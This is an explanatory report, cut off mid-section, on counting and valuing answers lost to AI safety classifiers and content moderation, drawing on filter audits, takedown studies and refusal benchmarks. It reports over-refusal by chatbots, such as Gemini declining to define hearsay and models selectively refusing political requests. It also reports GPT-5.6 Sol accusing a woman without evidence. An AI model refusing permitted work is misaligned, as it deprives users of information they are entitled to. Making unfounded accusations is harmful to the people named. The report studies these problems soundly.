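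OpenAI announced a separate limit for teenagers, who will get less practical information about weapons and security systems even if nothing suggests violent intent. OpenAI uses an automated system to estimate who is under 18. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age through an outside company, but until they do, they lose the same information as teenagers. OpenAI gave no figure for how often adults are misclassified.

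OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company did not list the measures the report would contain, and did not commit to publishing the number of chats ended automatically or the error rate of its age estimates. OpenAI did promise "relevant data", so some of these figures may still appear.

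### Ways to measure live losses

The most direct method is to draw a random sample of blocked requests from the service's logs and have people judge which ones were harmless. In the invented case at the start, about 998 of 1,000 sampled requests would be harmless, so a few days of work would give a good estimate of how many people the classifier wrongly stops. The reviewers would need to know the subject, because a question about snake venom may look alarming to someone who doesn't know that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on it. They would also have to run the harmless requests through the stronger model and check its answers, since the logs don't contain the answers users would have received.

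Sampling logs is a much worse way to find harmful requests that the classifier missed. In the invented case, only 5 of the 9.95 million allowed requests are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would have a 0.5 per cent chance of including at least one. If the reviewers found none, they still could not rule out about 3,000 missed requests. A developer can therefore measure its false positives from ordinary traffic but has to estimate its misses mainly from attacks that testers invent. This is a practical reason why the two rates may not appear side by side, though a developer can still publish its results from those tests.

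Privacy rules also determine who is in the sample. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of the model under this policy because it did not want to expose its private questions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible business customers use the model with no data retention, and it plans a system in which customers store the data themselves and by default carry out any human review. This protects customers' confidentiality, but a sample from Anthropic's own logs would then leave out many companies that use the model for specialised work.

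Before letting a classifier block requests, a developer can run it silently. The classifier examines live requests and records which ones it would have blocked, but every user still gets an answer. The developer can then measure the false positive rate for each subject before any user loses an answer, and reviewers can check the actual answers. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they tested their classifiers on sampled Claude.ai conversations. A silent trial offers no protection while it runs, so it would be hard to justify for a new model with dangerous abilities. In that case, the developer could run the trial on requests to an older model, though people may ask a more capable model harder questions. Because no one is blocked, a silent trial also can't show how users react to a block.

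A developer can measure those reactions by leaving the classifier on but letting a random share of flagged requests through, then comparing the users who got an answer with those who did not. Exempting 1 per cent of the flagged requests in the invented case would give about 500 harmless users their answers and, on average, let through one harmful request. That risk would be acceptable for some harms but reckless for others. The developer could limit it by exempting only the requests that the classifier scores as least dangerous, but would then learn nothing about the rest. A programme for vetted users, such as Anthropic's, is safer but cannot replace random exemptions, because the scientists it admits differ from those who never applied.

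Exempting people is better than exempting single requests for testing whether blocks drive users away. Someone who has one request exempted and the next three blocked may still give up on the service. Exempting the same people for several months would show whether they ask more questions about the affected subject than everyone else. But specialists are rare, so a random 1 per cent of users might include too few virologists to draw conclusions about them.

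User reports and appeals are cheap to collect and can reveal problems that the developer had not thought to look for, but they cannot establish how often requests are wrongly blocked. Suppose that a classifier wrongly blocks 50,000 people, of whom 500 appeal and 400 succeed. The 80 per cent success rate shows that reviewers often disree with the classifier when people appeal, but it provides no information about the 49,500 who did not. People who appeal are likely to be confident, persistent and fluent in the language of the form. The number of successful appeals is still useful as a minimum count of the people wrongly blocked. If OpenAI published how many adults had proved their age after the system took them for teenagers, outsiders would know that at least that many had temporarily lost access to information.

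Most of these methods miss people who stop asking. Suppose that 100,000 of a service's 10 million monthly requests concern biology and that the classifier wrongly blocks half of them, or 0.5 per cent of all requests. If four-fifths of the biology users leave for another chatbot, only 20,000 biology requests remain and the classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 of them. The developer would see the overall rate fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent even though the classifier had not changed.

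A developer can look for signs that a mitigation is driving users away by tracking the number of requests on each subject and comparing it with subjects the mitigation does not affect. A sharp fall in biology questions just after a new biology filter could suggest that users have left because of it, though school holidays or a rival's new product could also cause a fall. Sending the same set of harmless questions every month would show whether the classifier had changed, regardless of who was still using the service. The developer would have to ask the people who left to find out whether they got their answers elsewhere.

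## How audits of moderation and blocking count lawful material lost

Outsiders can rarely sample an AI company's logs, but for more than twenty years researchers have measured what filters, search engines and social networks wrongly block. They usually begin by defining the removed material, for example every comment that disappears from a page within two weeks. They draw a random sample of it, and people who know the law or the subject judge which items should have stayed. If a share *p* of *n* sampled items should have stayed, the estimate for all *N* removed items is *N* × *p*. The 95 per cent margin of error on *p* is about

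1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Suppose a platform removes 50,000 posts, and lawyers find that 300 of a random sample of 1,000 were lawful. The margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, so the platform probably removed between 13,600 and 16,400 lawful posts.

Each step can make the count misleading. The definition may include other material, such as posts that their authors deleted. A random sample from an archive represents only that archive, and companies often choose what goes into it. Reviewers may not see the conversation around a post, and a lawful post can still be false or worthless. The margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling, so it does not account for reviewers' mistakes or for anything unusual about the two weeks.

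Readers can also easily confuse the percentage of removed posts that were lawful with the percentage of lawful posts that were removed. In the example, the first is 30 per cent. If users had posted 10 million lawful items, the second would be 0.15 per cent. Neither percentage measures how much harm the removals prevented.

### Health pages behind pornography filters

One of the earliest audits measured both what filters wrongly blocked and what they were meant to block. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues published *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* in the medical journal JAMA in 2002, when the US Supreme Court was about to consider whether the government could require filters in libraries. They imitated teenagers' searches on 24 health topics and six pornographic ones, sorted the results by content, and ran about 3,000 health pages and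 516 pornographic pages through seven filtering products. Because they had classified the pages beforehand, they did not need a list of what the filters had blocked.

| Filter setting | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

*See No Evil* (2002), a summary from KFF, the health foundation that commissioned the work, concludes that filters can block pornography without seriously impeding health searches unless a school or library chooses the strictest settings. The increases between settings support this even better than the totals do. With 1,000 pages of each kind, moving from the least restrictive setting to the moderate one blocks 30 more pornographic pages and 36 more health pages. Moving from the moderate setting to the strictest blocks only 10 more pornographic pages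 but 190 more health pages, or 19 health pages for each pornographic one.

The averages understate the loss on some topics. Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 10 per cent of the health pages found with some search terms about sex and homosexuality, such as "condoms" and "gay". Teenagers looking for these pages may also have been the least willing to ask a librarian to lift the block.

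The figures count pages, so they only approximate the effects on people. A teenager whose first result is blocked can click on the second, which may contain the same advice. One who wants pornography can look for the 9 to 13 per cent of pages that get through. The products are long obsolete, but the study's design would still work for a chatbot's safety classifier. Few later audits of moderation have measured both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed material so directly.

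### Copyright notices sent to Google

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 lets an online service avoid liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material that a rightsholder reports. Many large rightsholders hire agencies whose software finds suspected copies and sends removal requests automatically. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined how often those requests were sound.

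Researchers obtained 108 million copyright takedown requests that companies had passed to Lumen, a public archive, between May and October 2013. They and a team of law students checked a random sample of 1,826 by hand. In 4.2 per cent of these, the reported material was plainly not the work the rightsholder had named. A request for Paramount named the film *An Officer and a Gentleman* but pointed to *Anchorman*, and one about a song by the singer Usher pointed to a film called *House of Usher*. The team doubted the validity of 28.4 per cent of the requests, most often because the request did not clearly identify the work or the material. In 7.3 per cent of all the requests checked, the material might have qualified as fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

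If 4.2 per cent of the whole collection was mistargeted, that is about 4.5 million requests. Urban and colleagues gave a range of 2 to 7 million, using a margin of 2.29 percentage points, which is right for a share near 50 per cent. For a share of 4.2 per cent, the margin is 0.9 points, which gives a range of about 3.6 to 5.5 million.

A bigger source of uncertainty is the 26 per cent of cases in which the reported material had already gone when the reviewers looked for it. They assumed that these requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. If the missing pages resembled the rest, the share of mistargeted requests would be closer to 5.7 per cent. Google had also withheld duplicate requests and some of those it had rejected, so the archive probably contained a smaller share of flawed requests than Google received overall.

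A flawed request does not always deprive readers of lawful material. *Anchorman* was also a Paramount film, so the link may well have led to a pirated copy even though the request named the wrong title. One agency sent 57,555 requests about file-sharing sites that had shut down long before, so removing those links took nothing from readers. More than two-thirds of the sampled requests concerned sites for finding or downloading shared files. The lawful pages that readers lost therefore probably make up well under 28.4 per cent of the total, and could make up less than 4.2 per cent.

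Rightsholders' supporters attacked the study when it appeared. A commentary on a University of Akron blog objected that 1,826 requests were a tiny part of 108 million and that the sampling was unclear. The size of the collection hardly matters, since a random sample of 1,826 is about as precise for 108 million requests as for one million. Urban and colleagues also explained that they drew the main sample at random from the whole collection and used narrower groups for separate questions. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* makes the stronger point that the notices were mostly addressed to Google. Google's web search accounted for 99.8 per cent of the requests, so news reports that almost 30 per cent of all piracy requests were problematic went beyond the evidence, as the researchers' own warnings about generalising imply. Google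 helped fund the work, but Urban and colleagues state that no funder saw the methods or results before publication.

The result depends heavily on which material is sampled. The team questioned 70.2 per cent of the requests in a separate sample from Google's image search, but one person had sent more than half of that sample, all on improper grounds. Without that person's requests, the share was 36.8 per cent.

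Urban and colleagues did not compare downloads with and without the removals, so they did not measure how much piracy the requests prevented. Their interviews suggest a modest benefit. Rightsholders called search removals useful but no "silver bullet", and several acknowledged that search engines send little traffic to the most popular pirate sites.

### Deleted comments in France, Germany and Sweden

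Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) threatened large social networks with heavy fines if they systematically failed to remove illegal content. Critics expected the companies to delete lawful posts to avoid fines. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, tested this in *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) by comparing Germany with France and Sweden.

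Its researchers chose 20 of the largest media and political pages in each country, ten on Facebook and ten on YouTube. For two weeks in June and July 2023, software copied the comments under recent posts every eight or ten minutes and noted which ones later disappeared. Legal experts from each country then judged 1,000 deleted comments per platform in Germany and France, and all the deleted comments in Sweden, roughly 800 per platform.

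| Country and platform | Comments collected | Share deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, YouTube | 201,349 | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| Germany, Facebook | 353,378 | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| France, YouTube | 173,516 | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| France, Facebook | 353,366 | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 19,905 | 4.07% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 175,217 | 0.46% | 94.6% |

Weighting each sample by the number of deletions it represents gives an estimate of about 2,200 illegal and 41,000 lawful comments among the 43,497 deleted. Nearly 23,000 of the lawful comments were on German YouTube channels, where they made up about 11 per cent of all comments posted.

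The software could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the author had deleted a comment. The think tank points out that Meta, Facebook's owner, itself found between 88.8 and 94.8 per cent of the content it took action on. That range covers only content Meta acted on, so it does not show what share of the deleted comments Meta removed. The software would also have missed comments deleted within a few minutes of posting. If automated systems catch the most blatant illegal comments immediately, the comments left to study would include a larger share of lawful ones than the full set of deletions.

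The evidence that NetzDG caused platforms to delete lawful comments is weak. The law applied to both Facebook and YouTube, yet German Facebook pages lost about half the share of comments that French pages did, and only slightly more than Swedish pages. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook, by some of the same organisations, found that 6.2 per cent of comments disappeared and that only 1.1 per cent of those were illegal. Denmark had no equivalent law, but the share of deleted comments that were lawful was the same there as on German YouTube.

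The Future of Free Speech's data cannot support its further suggestion that removing too much lawful content may be a bigger problem than leaving illegal content online. The lawyers did not examine the comments that stayed up, so they measured neither the illegal material that remained nor the harm that the deletions prevented.

The number of lawful comments deleted is also a poor measure of how much accurate information readers lose. Depending on the sample, between 56.2 and 83.2 per cent of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion with no insult or hate speech. Published examples of these include a Swedish woman's account of giving birth without anaesthesia and a German comment that there is no climate crisis. A reader might learn something true from the first, but the second would misinform them. On the Swedish Facebook pages, 29.5 per cent of the deleted comments were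 spam, which few readers would miss.

The annual estimate's narrow margin can give false confidence. The think tank multiplied its two-week total by 26 to get 1,130,922 deletions a year on the 60 pages, with a 95 per cent range of less than 1 per cent either way. That range is valid only if the two weeks were typical. In France, those weeks included the police killing of 17-year-old Nahel Merzouk and the riots that followed, which dominated many of the deleted comments.

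### When a loss is needless

European law's test for blocking orders requires evidence about both the harm prevented and the lawful material lost. In *UPC Telekabel Wien* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an order requiring an Austrian internet provider to block kino.to, a site offering films without permission. The court allowed such orders, even when the provider chooses the method, on two conditions. The block must not needlessly deprive users of lawful information, and it must at least make the infringing material difficult to reach and seriously discourage people from seeking it. National law must also let users challenge the provider's measures in court once they know about them.

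An auditor can measure much of this by listing what a block makes unavailable, having lawyers judge whether a sample of it is lawful, and tracking how many people still reach the films the block targets, including through copies of the site at new addresses. To decide whether a loss is needless, the auditor must also test a narrower method. Suppose a provider blocks a film site by the numerical address of its server, which also cuts off 40 unrelated websites hosted there. If blocking only the film site's name would stop just as many visits to it, the loss of the other 40 was needless.

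When the narrower method prevents slightly less harm, measurement alone cannot determine how much lawful information the broader method's extra protection is worth, so someone has to decide. At their strictest setting, the 2002 filters blocked one percentage point more pornography than at the moderate one and 19 points more health information. Most people would probably call that loss excessive, but it was not strictly needless, since the strictest setting gave slightly more protection.

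The ruling concerns internet providers and copyright, so it does not bind a chatbot developer that blocks a name. But its reasoning would have been a problem for OpenAI in Brian Hood's case. The newer ChatGPT gave a correct account of his past, so blocking all questions about it in the older version may have deprived users of more information than necessary. OpenAI could answer that the older model was harder to correct, but only a test of that model would show whether this was true.

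### Search results removed from a person's name

Search engines have had to weigh a complainant's interests against the public's more often than any chatbot developer has. A 2014 ruling lets people in Europe ask a search engine to remove results from searches for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, outdated or excessive. The search engine must also consider the public interest, including the person's role in public life.

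The loss to other users is narrower than with ChatGPT's name filter. The page stays online, and people can still find it by searching for the event or organisation instead of the name. Google removes the result from its European search services and uses location data to hide it from users in the requester's country.

Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* reports that the company had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6.8 million web addresses by mid-February 2025. It had decided on 5.9 million of the addresses and delisted 51.3 per cent of them. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, calculated from Google's data that Google had delisted over 60 per cent of the addresses requested in 2024, so the long-run average may understate recent approvals. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that people in Poland sent nearly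 24,200 requests in 2025, up from about 13,800 in 2024, and that Google approves about half.

The other 48.7 per cent of cases include those in which Google decided that people needed the information. They also include requests that Google declined because the address was a duplicate, for technical reasons, or because the requester had another solution. The total does not separate these groups, so it cannot be used to measure how often the public's interest prevailed.

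The published examples show more about how Google weighs the two sides. Google refused to delist 11 pages about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional conduct, because the politician had a current public role. It also kept four news articles about a Belgian who had received a seven-year sentence for sexual abuse, citing the severity of the crime and the time since the sentence ended. But it delisted 12 pages about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings over banned nationalist song lyrics, because the person had been a student and was not politically active, and a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions.

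In these cases, Google considered the person's public role, the seriousness of the matter and how long ago it happened. Google does not mention how many people searched for the name, what they wanted to know or whether they could easily find it elsewhere. The requester can argue the case and receives an explanation if Google refuses, but searchers who would have found the page have no part in the decision and nobody to represent them.

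Removals are also concentrated among certain people and subjects. *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, an analysis of 3.2 million web addresses, found that 1,000 requesters accounted for 16 per cent of requests and that 17 per cent of removals related to the requester's legal history, including crimes. Some of those pages describe old or minor matters that few people need to know about, but others could matter a great deal to an employer or a new business partner. An overall approval rate cannot show how often Google removed pages of the second kind.

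### What appeals and public databases leave out

Platforms often publish the number of removals they reversed on appeal, which outsiders can easily mistake for the number of errors. US copyright law lets a user whose material is removed send a counter-notice asking for its return. Urban and colleagues found no counter-notices in either of their samples, and the companies they interviewed described the procedure as impractical and rarely used. Counting successful counter-notices would therefore have found no mistakes in a sample where 4.2 per cent of requests named the wrong work.

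Users had good reasons not to object. Many did not understand the procedure, and a counter-notice could expose them to a lawsuit. The material also had to stay down for ten days, and by then a comment on the news or an advertisement for an event may be useless. On social networks, users may not know which rule they broke. Only a quarter of the pages in the study of deleted comments published moderation rules of their own.

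Also, only the person whose material disappeared can appeal. Readers who would have learned from it usually don't know that it existed. If a page's owner no longer cares about it, a thousand readers can lose access without anyone filing an appeal.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has made removals much easier to count. Online platforms, except small ones, must send the European Commission a statement of reasons for each restriction on users' content, and the Commission publishes these statements in a searchable database. Each entry gives the kind of restriction, the law or company rule behind it, and whether automation helped to find the content or decide the case. The database would remove one ambiguity in the study of deleted comments, because it excludes comments deleted by their authors or by page owners.

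The database does not contain the removed posts, so nobody can use it to judge whether a removal was right. It also does not record whether the user appealed and won. Platforms separately publish total complaints and reversals, along with their own calculations of how accurate their automated systems are. Vetted researchers can apply to the largest platforms for non-public data, which might let them independently check a sample of removed posts. The reporting duty covers content that users supply, so a chatbot's refusal to answer a question would not normally create an entry.

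### Auditing answers that a chatbot never gave

A researcher who saved a copy of a post before it was removed can still inspect it, but an auditor studying a chatbot has to reconstruct the missing answer. Outsiders usually cannot run the model without the mitigation, so they need a substitute for the answer it would have given.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia and other chatbots for comparison. It analysed 156,486 replies from 14 model versions asked, in up to six languages, to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures. Another model compared each reply with the person's Wikipedia summary and classified 3.3 per cent of the replies as refusals and 8.8 per cent as descriptions that did not match the person.

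Refusals varied with the developer's country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Gemini also refused more often with the default filters than with nearly all filters off, but the two tests used different versions of the model, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

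Users lose little from some of the refusals. Gemini's reply to a question about Michael Collins listed two prominent people of that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut. The evaluating model labelled this a refusal, although a user could get an answer by specifying which one they meant. Noels and colleagues also count replies that disclaim knowledge of the person, and suggest that this caution may be a form of censorship. Counting such replies seems too strict where the model would otherwise have invented a biography.

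Noels and colleagues used agreement between models to find omissions in the replies that did describe the person. For example, they counted an omission when a reply did not mention a kind of crime that at least 80 per cent of the models giving a valid description had linked to that person. They did the same for human rights and the United Nations' development goals, and included praise as well as accusations. In English, GPT-4o left out at least one widely reported kind of crime for 9 per cent of the 310 figures from one group of developed countries about whom the models agreed.

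Agreement between models is a poor guide to the truth. The method finds no omission if every model avoids a subject, and if most models repeat a false accusation, a chatbot that correctly leaves it out could appear to be censoring. Agreement was also rare for some groups. The models agreed on a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, too few for a reliable comparison. Short replies also mention less, and the three models with the highest omission rates gave shorter replies on average.

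The public figures in the study were also famous enough to have Wikipedia articles in all six languages. The results are therefore weak evidence about someone like Hood. Fewer people ask about such people, and an auditor would have fewer sources to check against.

A July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, compared how ten commercial models responded to seven kinds of politically critical request about different countries. The requests were in English, came from a user in Australia, and included writing a pamphlet or a limerick and giving reasons to join a protest. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism,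 such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but refused to write one against Thailand's king or China's leader.

Because only the target of each task changes, the comparison is good evidence of unequal treatment but weaker evidence of information loss. A user who is refused a limerick loses no facts, though a pamphlet or a list of reasons to protest might have contained some. The Board could have measured information loss more directly by asking factual questions with known answers, such as how many people a government had imprisoned for insulting its leader.

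Comparing a model's answers across languages can also show that it withholds an answer in one language that it can give in another. ABC News describes a study by researchers at American universities, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy. In Chinese, it gave the vaguer answer that this depended on the definition.

Neither study shows that a developer's mitigation caused the difference. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause and suggested that models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have weighed legal risks. The university researchers studied models trained on text that governments had influenced, and found no evidence that governments had tried to change what chatbots say. If a fact was missing from the training data, removing a filter would not restore it.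 Outside auditors can therefore show that some users get less information than others, but they usually need the developer's help to find out how much of the gap a mitigation caused.

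## Putting a value on a lost answer

To judge whether a mitigation was worthwhile, a developer has to count the lost answers, estimate how much they mattered, and compare that loss with the harm prevented.

### The value of information

In decision theory, an answer is worth the expected result of a person's best choice with it, minus the expected result of their best choice without it:

value = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)].

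Here *s* is the unknown fact, *a* is an action the person could take, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how well that action turns out. E is the average over the possible facts, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. In the first term the person learns the fact before choosing, and in the second they choose without knowing it.

Suppose a homeowner is considering a cheap builder who she thinks has a 10 per cent chance of being a fraud. If she hires him, she will save $2,000 if he is honest and lose $10,000 if he is a fraud, so her expected gain is 0.9 × $2,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 = $800. Turning him down gains her $0, so without further information she hires him. If a chatbot can reliably tell her whether he has a record of fraud, she hires him only if he is honest. Her expected gain is then 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800, so the answer is worth $1,800 − $800 = $1,000 to her.

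A filter on the builder's name blocks one answer for each person or company that asks about him, but the value of that answer varies. It is worth nothing to a neighbour who has already hired someone else, because it would not change what he does. It is worth $100 to a customer who is 99 per cent sure the builder is honest, and $10,000 to a company that has the same doubts as the homeowner but ten times as much at stake.

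A wrong answer can be worse than no answer. If the chatbot is right only half the time and the homeowner believes whatever it tells her, her expected result is 0.45 × $2,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $400, half the $800 she could expect without asking. If she knew how unreliable it was, she would ignore it and still expect $800.

People also ask questions out of curiosity, and the formula gives those answers no value unless *u* includes the pleasure of knowing. The main obstacle to using the formula, though, is that a developer would need to know each user's options, stakes and prior beliefs, which rarely appear in chat logs.

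### What people would accept to give up a service

Most people pay nothing for search engines or chatbots, so economists cannot use prices to estimate what these services are worth to users. Instead, they ask how much money people would accept to give a service up.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered each American Facebook user in their study a single amount between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for a month. They carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, picked at random, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. In 2016, the median user needed about $48 to accept.

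Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put a similar question to 1,908 American users of AI chatbots in March 2026. The researchers asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. This time the choices were hypothetical. The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who accepted each amount. The median, where half would accept, was about $11.40. The mean was $124.50, because a minority valued the tools very highly. The mean is probably too low, since 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500 and the calculation counted no value above that.

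Multiplying the mean by the number of users gives a total benefit of $172 billion a year in the United States. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?* updates the total to $183 billion as of July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the value per user had fallen slightly.

Dividing these figures by the number of questions a person asks gives a rough value per question. For someone who asks 100 questions a month, the mean is about $1.25 a question and the median is about 11 cents. The filter in the earlier example, which blocked a person's name, removed 8,000 correct answers and 500 wrong ones. The correct answers would be worth about $10,000 at the mean or about $900 at the median. The mean is the right figure for a total only if the people who lost answers resemble the average user.

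Even then, the division is unsound. The respondents imagined losing every chatbot at once, while someone who loses one answer can try another chatbot or a search engine. Valuations depend heavily on whether such alternatives remain. In a hypothetical survey from the 2019 study, the median American wanted $17,530 to go without all search engines for a year, and presumably few would ask for nearly that much to give up just one. The average could also be far too low for an answer that prevents a serious mistake.

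People also can't put a price on a fact they don't know exists. Users who believe a chatbot's false answers will count those answers toward the value they place on the service, even though the answers may harm them.

The figures also depend heavily on who answers and how the researchers ask. In the 2019 study, students in a European laboratory needed a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for one month. In the American survey, the median for giving up all instant messaging for a year was $155.

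The method would work better for a whole subject than for one answer. A developer could offer biologists real money to spend a month using a version of its chatbot that does not answer biology questions. It would have to recruit biologists directly, because a general survey would include too few of them. If a filter blocked only a single name, almost everyone would accept the smallest payment, and the survey would reveal little about the few people who needed the answer.

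### Benefits to people who never asked

A journalist who gets an accurate answer about a mayor may pass it on to thousands of readers. A survey of how much money users would accept to give up an answer leaves out the benefit to those readers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate omits such effects on others.

These wider benefits are the basis of an old argument that liability for false statements leads to too little speech. Suppose that answering a question about an official brings the public $100 in benefits but risks errors with an expected harm of $10. The public is $90 better off with the answer. But if the developer earns only $2 from answering and must pay for the full $10 of harm, it is better off blocking the question.

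There is good evidence that companies keep only a small part of the benefits. The 2019 study cites an estimate that producers capture 2.2 per cent of the gains from innovation. For chatbots, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue at $14.2 billion in 2025, about 8 per cent of what they estimate American users alone gain in a year.

The argument also assumes that the developer pays for all the harm, which is much more doubtful. Brian Hood dropped his case because of the cost, and Mark Walters lost his. If the developer in the example expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, answering would cost it $1 and earn it $2, so it would answer. Liability produces too little speech only when developers' share of the harm is large enough relative to their share of the benefits. Falsehoods spread too, so a developer that counts the readers of an accurate article should also count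 people who hear a false story second-hand.

### Net benefit

Doctors face a similar trade-off when a test for a disease sends some healthy people for unnecessary treatment. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain a way to compare such tests without putting a price on anything:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

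For a safety classifier, *n* is the number of requests it screens. TP (true positives) is the number of harmful requests it blocks, and FP (false positives) is the number of harmless ones. The threshold probability *p* is the lowest chance of harm at which the developer thinks a request should be blocked.

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) follows from the meaning of the threshold. When a request's chance of being harmful is exactly *p*, blocking and answering are equally good, so the expected gain from blocking, *p* times the harm avoided, equals the expected loss, (1 − *p*) times the harm done by refusing a harmless request. If *p* is 10 per cent, the fraction is 1/9, so one harmful answer is as bad as nine wrongly blocked requests. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) treats this nine as the exchange rate, the number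 of false positives that are worth one true positive.

The 2016 article gives the example of 100 men who might need a biopsy for prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumour. Doctors could biopsy all of them, or only the 72 with a high level of a new blood marker. Using the marker would find 22 of the tumours and lead to 50 unnecessary biopsies instead of 75. For a doctor willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one tumour, the net benefit is 25% − 75% × 1/9 = 16.7% for biopsying everyone and 22% − 50% × 1/9 = 16.4% for using the marker. Biopsying everyone is slightly better because the marker misses three tumours and spares only 25 men an unnecessary biopsy, or about eight for each tumour missed. For a doctor who would do no more than five biopsies to find one tumour, using the marker is better.

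Since people disagree about *p*, Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating the net benefit over a range of reasonable values. If the same option is best throughout the range, the disagreement doesn't affect which one to choose.

The formula can also reveal the value judgement behind a safeguard already in use. In the earlier invented example of a service with 10 million requests, a classifier stopped 95 harmful requests and blocked about 50,000 harmless ones. The classifier has a positive net benefit only if *p* is below about 0.19 per cent. A developer who switches it on is therefore treating one harmful answer as at least as bad as 526 refusals of harmless requests.

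A single threshold still doesn't account for differences between requests. Dominitz and Manski (2026) point out in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* that the best threshold can vary between patients, although medical guidelines often use one threshold for everybody. Developers may likewise need different thresholds for different subjects.

### UtilityBench and the cost of a refusal

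The benchmark *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) sets an explicit penalty for unnecessary refusals. A model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses *L* points for a wrong one, where *L* depends on how serious the mistake would be. It also earns 1 point for declining a question that nobody could answer from the information given, but loses *C* points, normally 2, for declining a question that does have an answer.

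The cost *C* represents the follow-up work that a refusal causes, for example for customer support staff. Lei and colleagues prove that assigning a cost to each unnecessary refusal is equivalent to limiting their total number. Suppose a company's staff can handle 100 refused questions a day. The model should then refuse the 100 questions on which answering has the largest expected loss. If the question with the next-largest expected loss would lose 2 points on average, refusing it too would save 2 points, and setting *C* to 2 points would lead to the same choices as the limit. A developer that finds it hard to choose *C* can therefore set a limit, as Anthropic's researchers did for their early classifiers, and work out the value of *C* it implies.

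Under these rules, a model should answer a question when its chance of being right is at least (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). If the penalty for a mistake is 14 points, that chance must be at least 80 per cent. If the penalty is 2 points, the model should always answer, because even a wrong answer is no worse than a refusal.

The benchmark has 15,000 questions. Half come from 17 existing tests in fields such as law, medicine and coding, and half cannot be answered properly, often because they leave out essential information. To set *L*, Lei and colleagues showed several language models four questions at a time and asked which would have the worst and the mildest consequences if someone relied on a wrong answer. They combined the choices into a scale with the median *L* set at 2. The values range from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1. When 25 students ranked 1,500 questions, their rankings had a correlation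 of 0.71 with the models' rankings, which is fairly good agreement on a subjective matter.

The model with the most correct answers was far from the best of the 20 tested. The final score runs from 0 for the worst possible performance to 1 for the best.

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 | 1st |
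| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 | 14th |

One question describes two women approaching a man in a bar and asks which was a prostitute. GPT-5.6 Sol named one of them with no evidence, while Gemini declined to answer. But Gemini also declined to explain when evidence counts as hearsay, a standard legal definition that GPT-5.6 Sol gave correctly.

The ranking changes little when *C* is between 0.5 and 4. From about 8 upwards, models that answer more freely begin to overtake cautious ones, so the result depends on how bad we judge a refusal to be. The benchmark also favours caution far more than ordinary traffic would, because half of its questions call for a refusal.

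UtilityBench measures how well models recognise that they cannot answer, and the models were told to decline when unsure. It does not test safety refusals. Its greatest weakness for valuing lost answers is that *C* is the same for every question. A mistake about medicine can do many times more harm than one about cocktails, but an unnecessary refusal loses 2 points in both cases.

### The break-even point for a name filter

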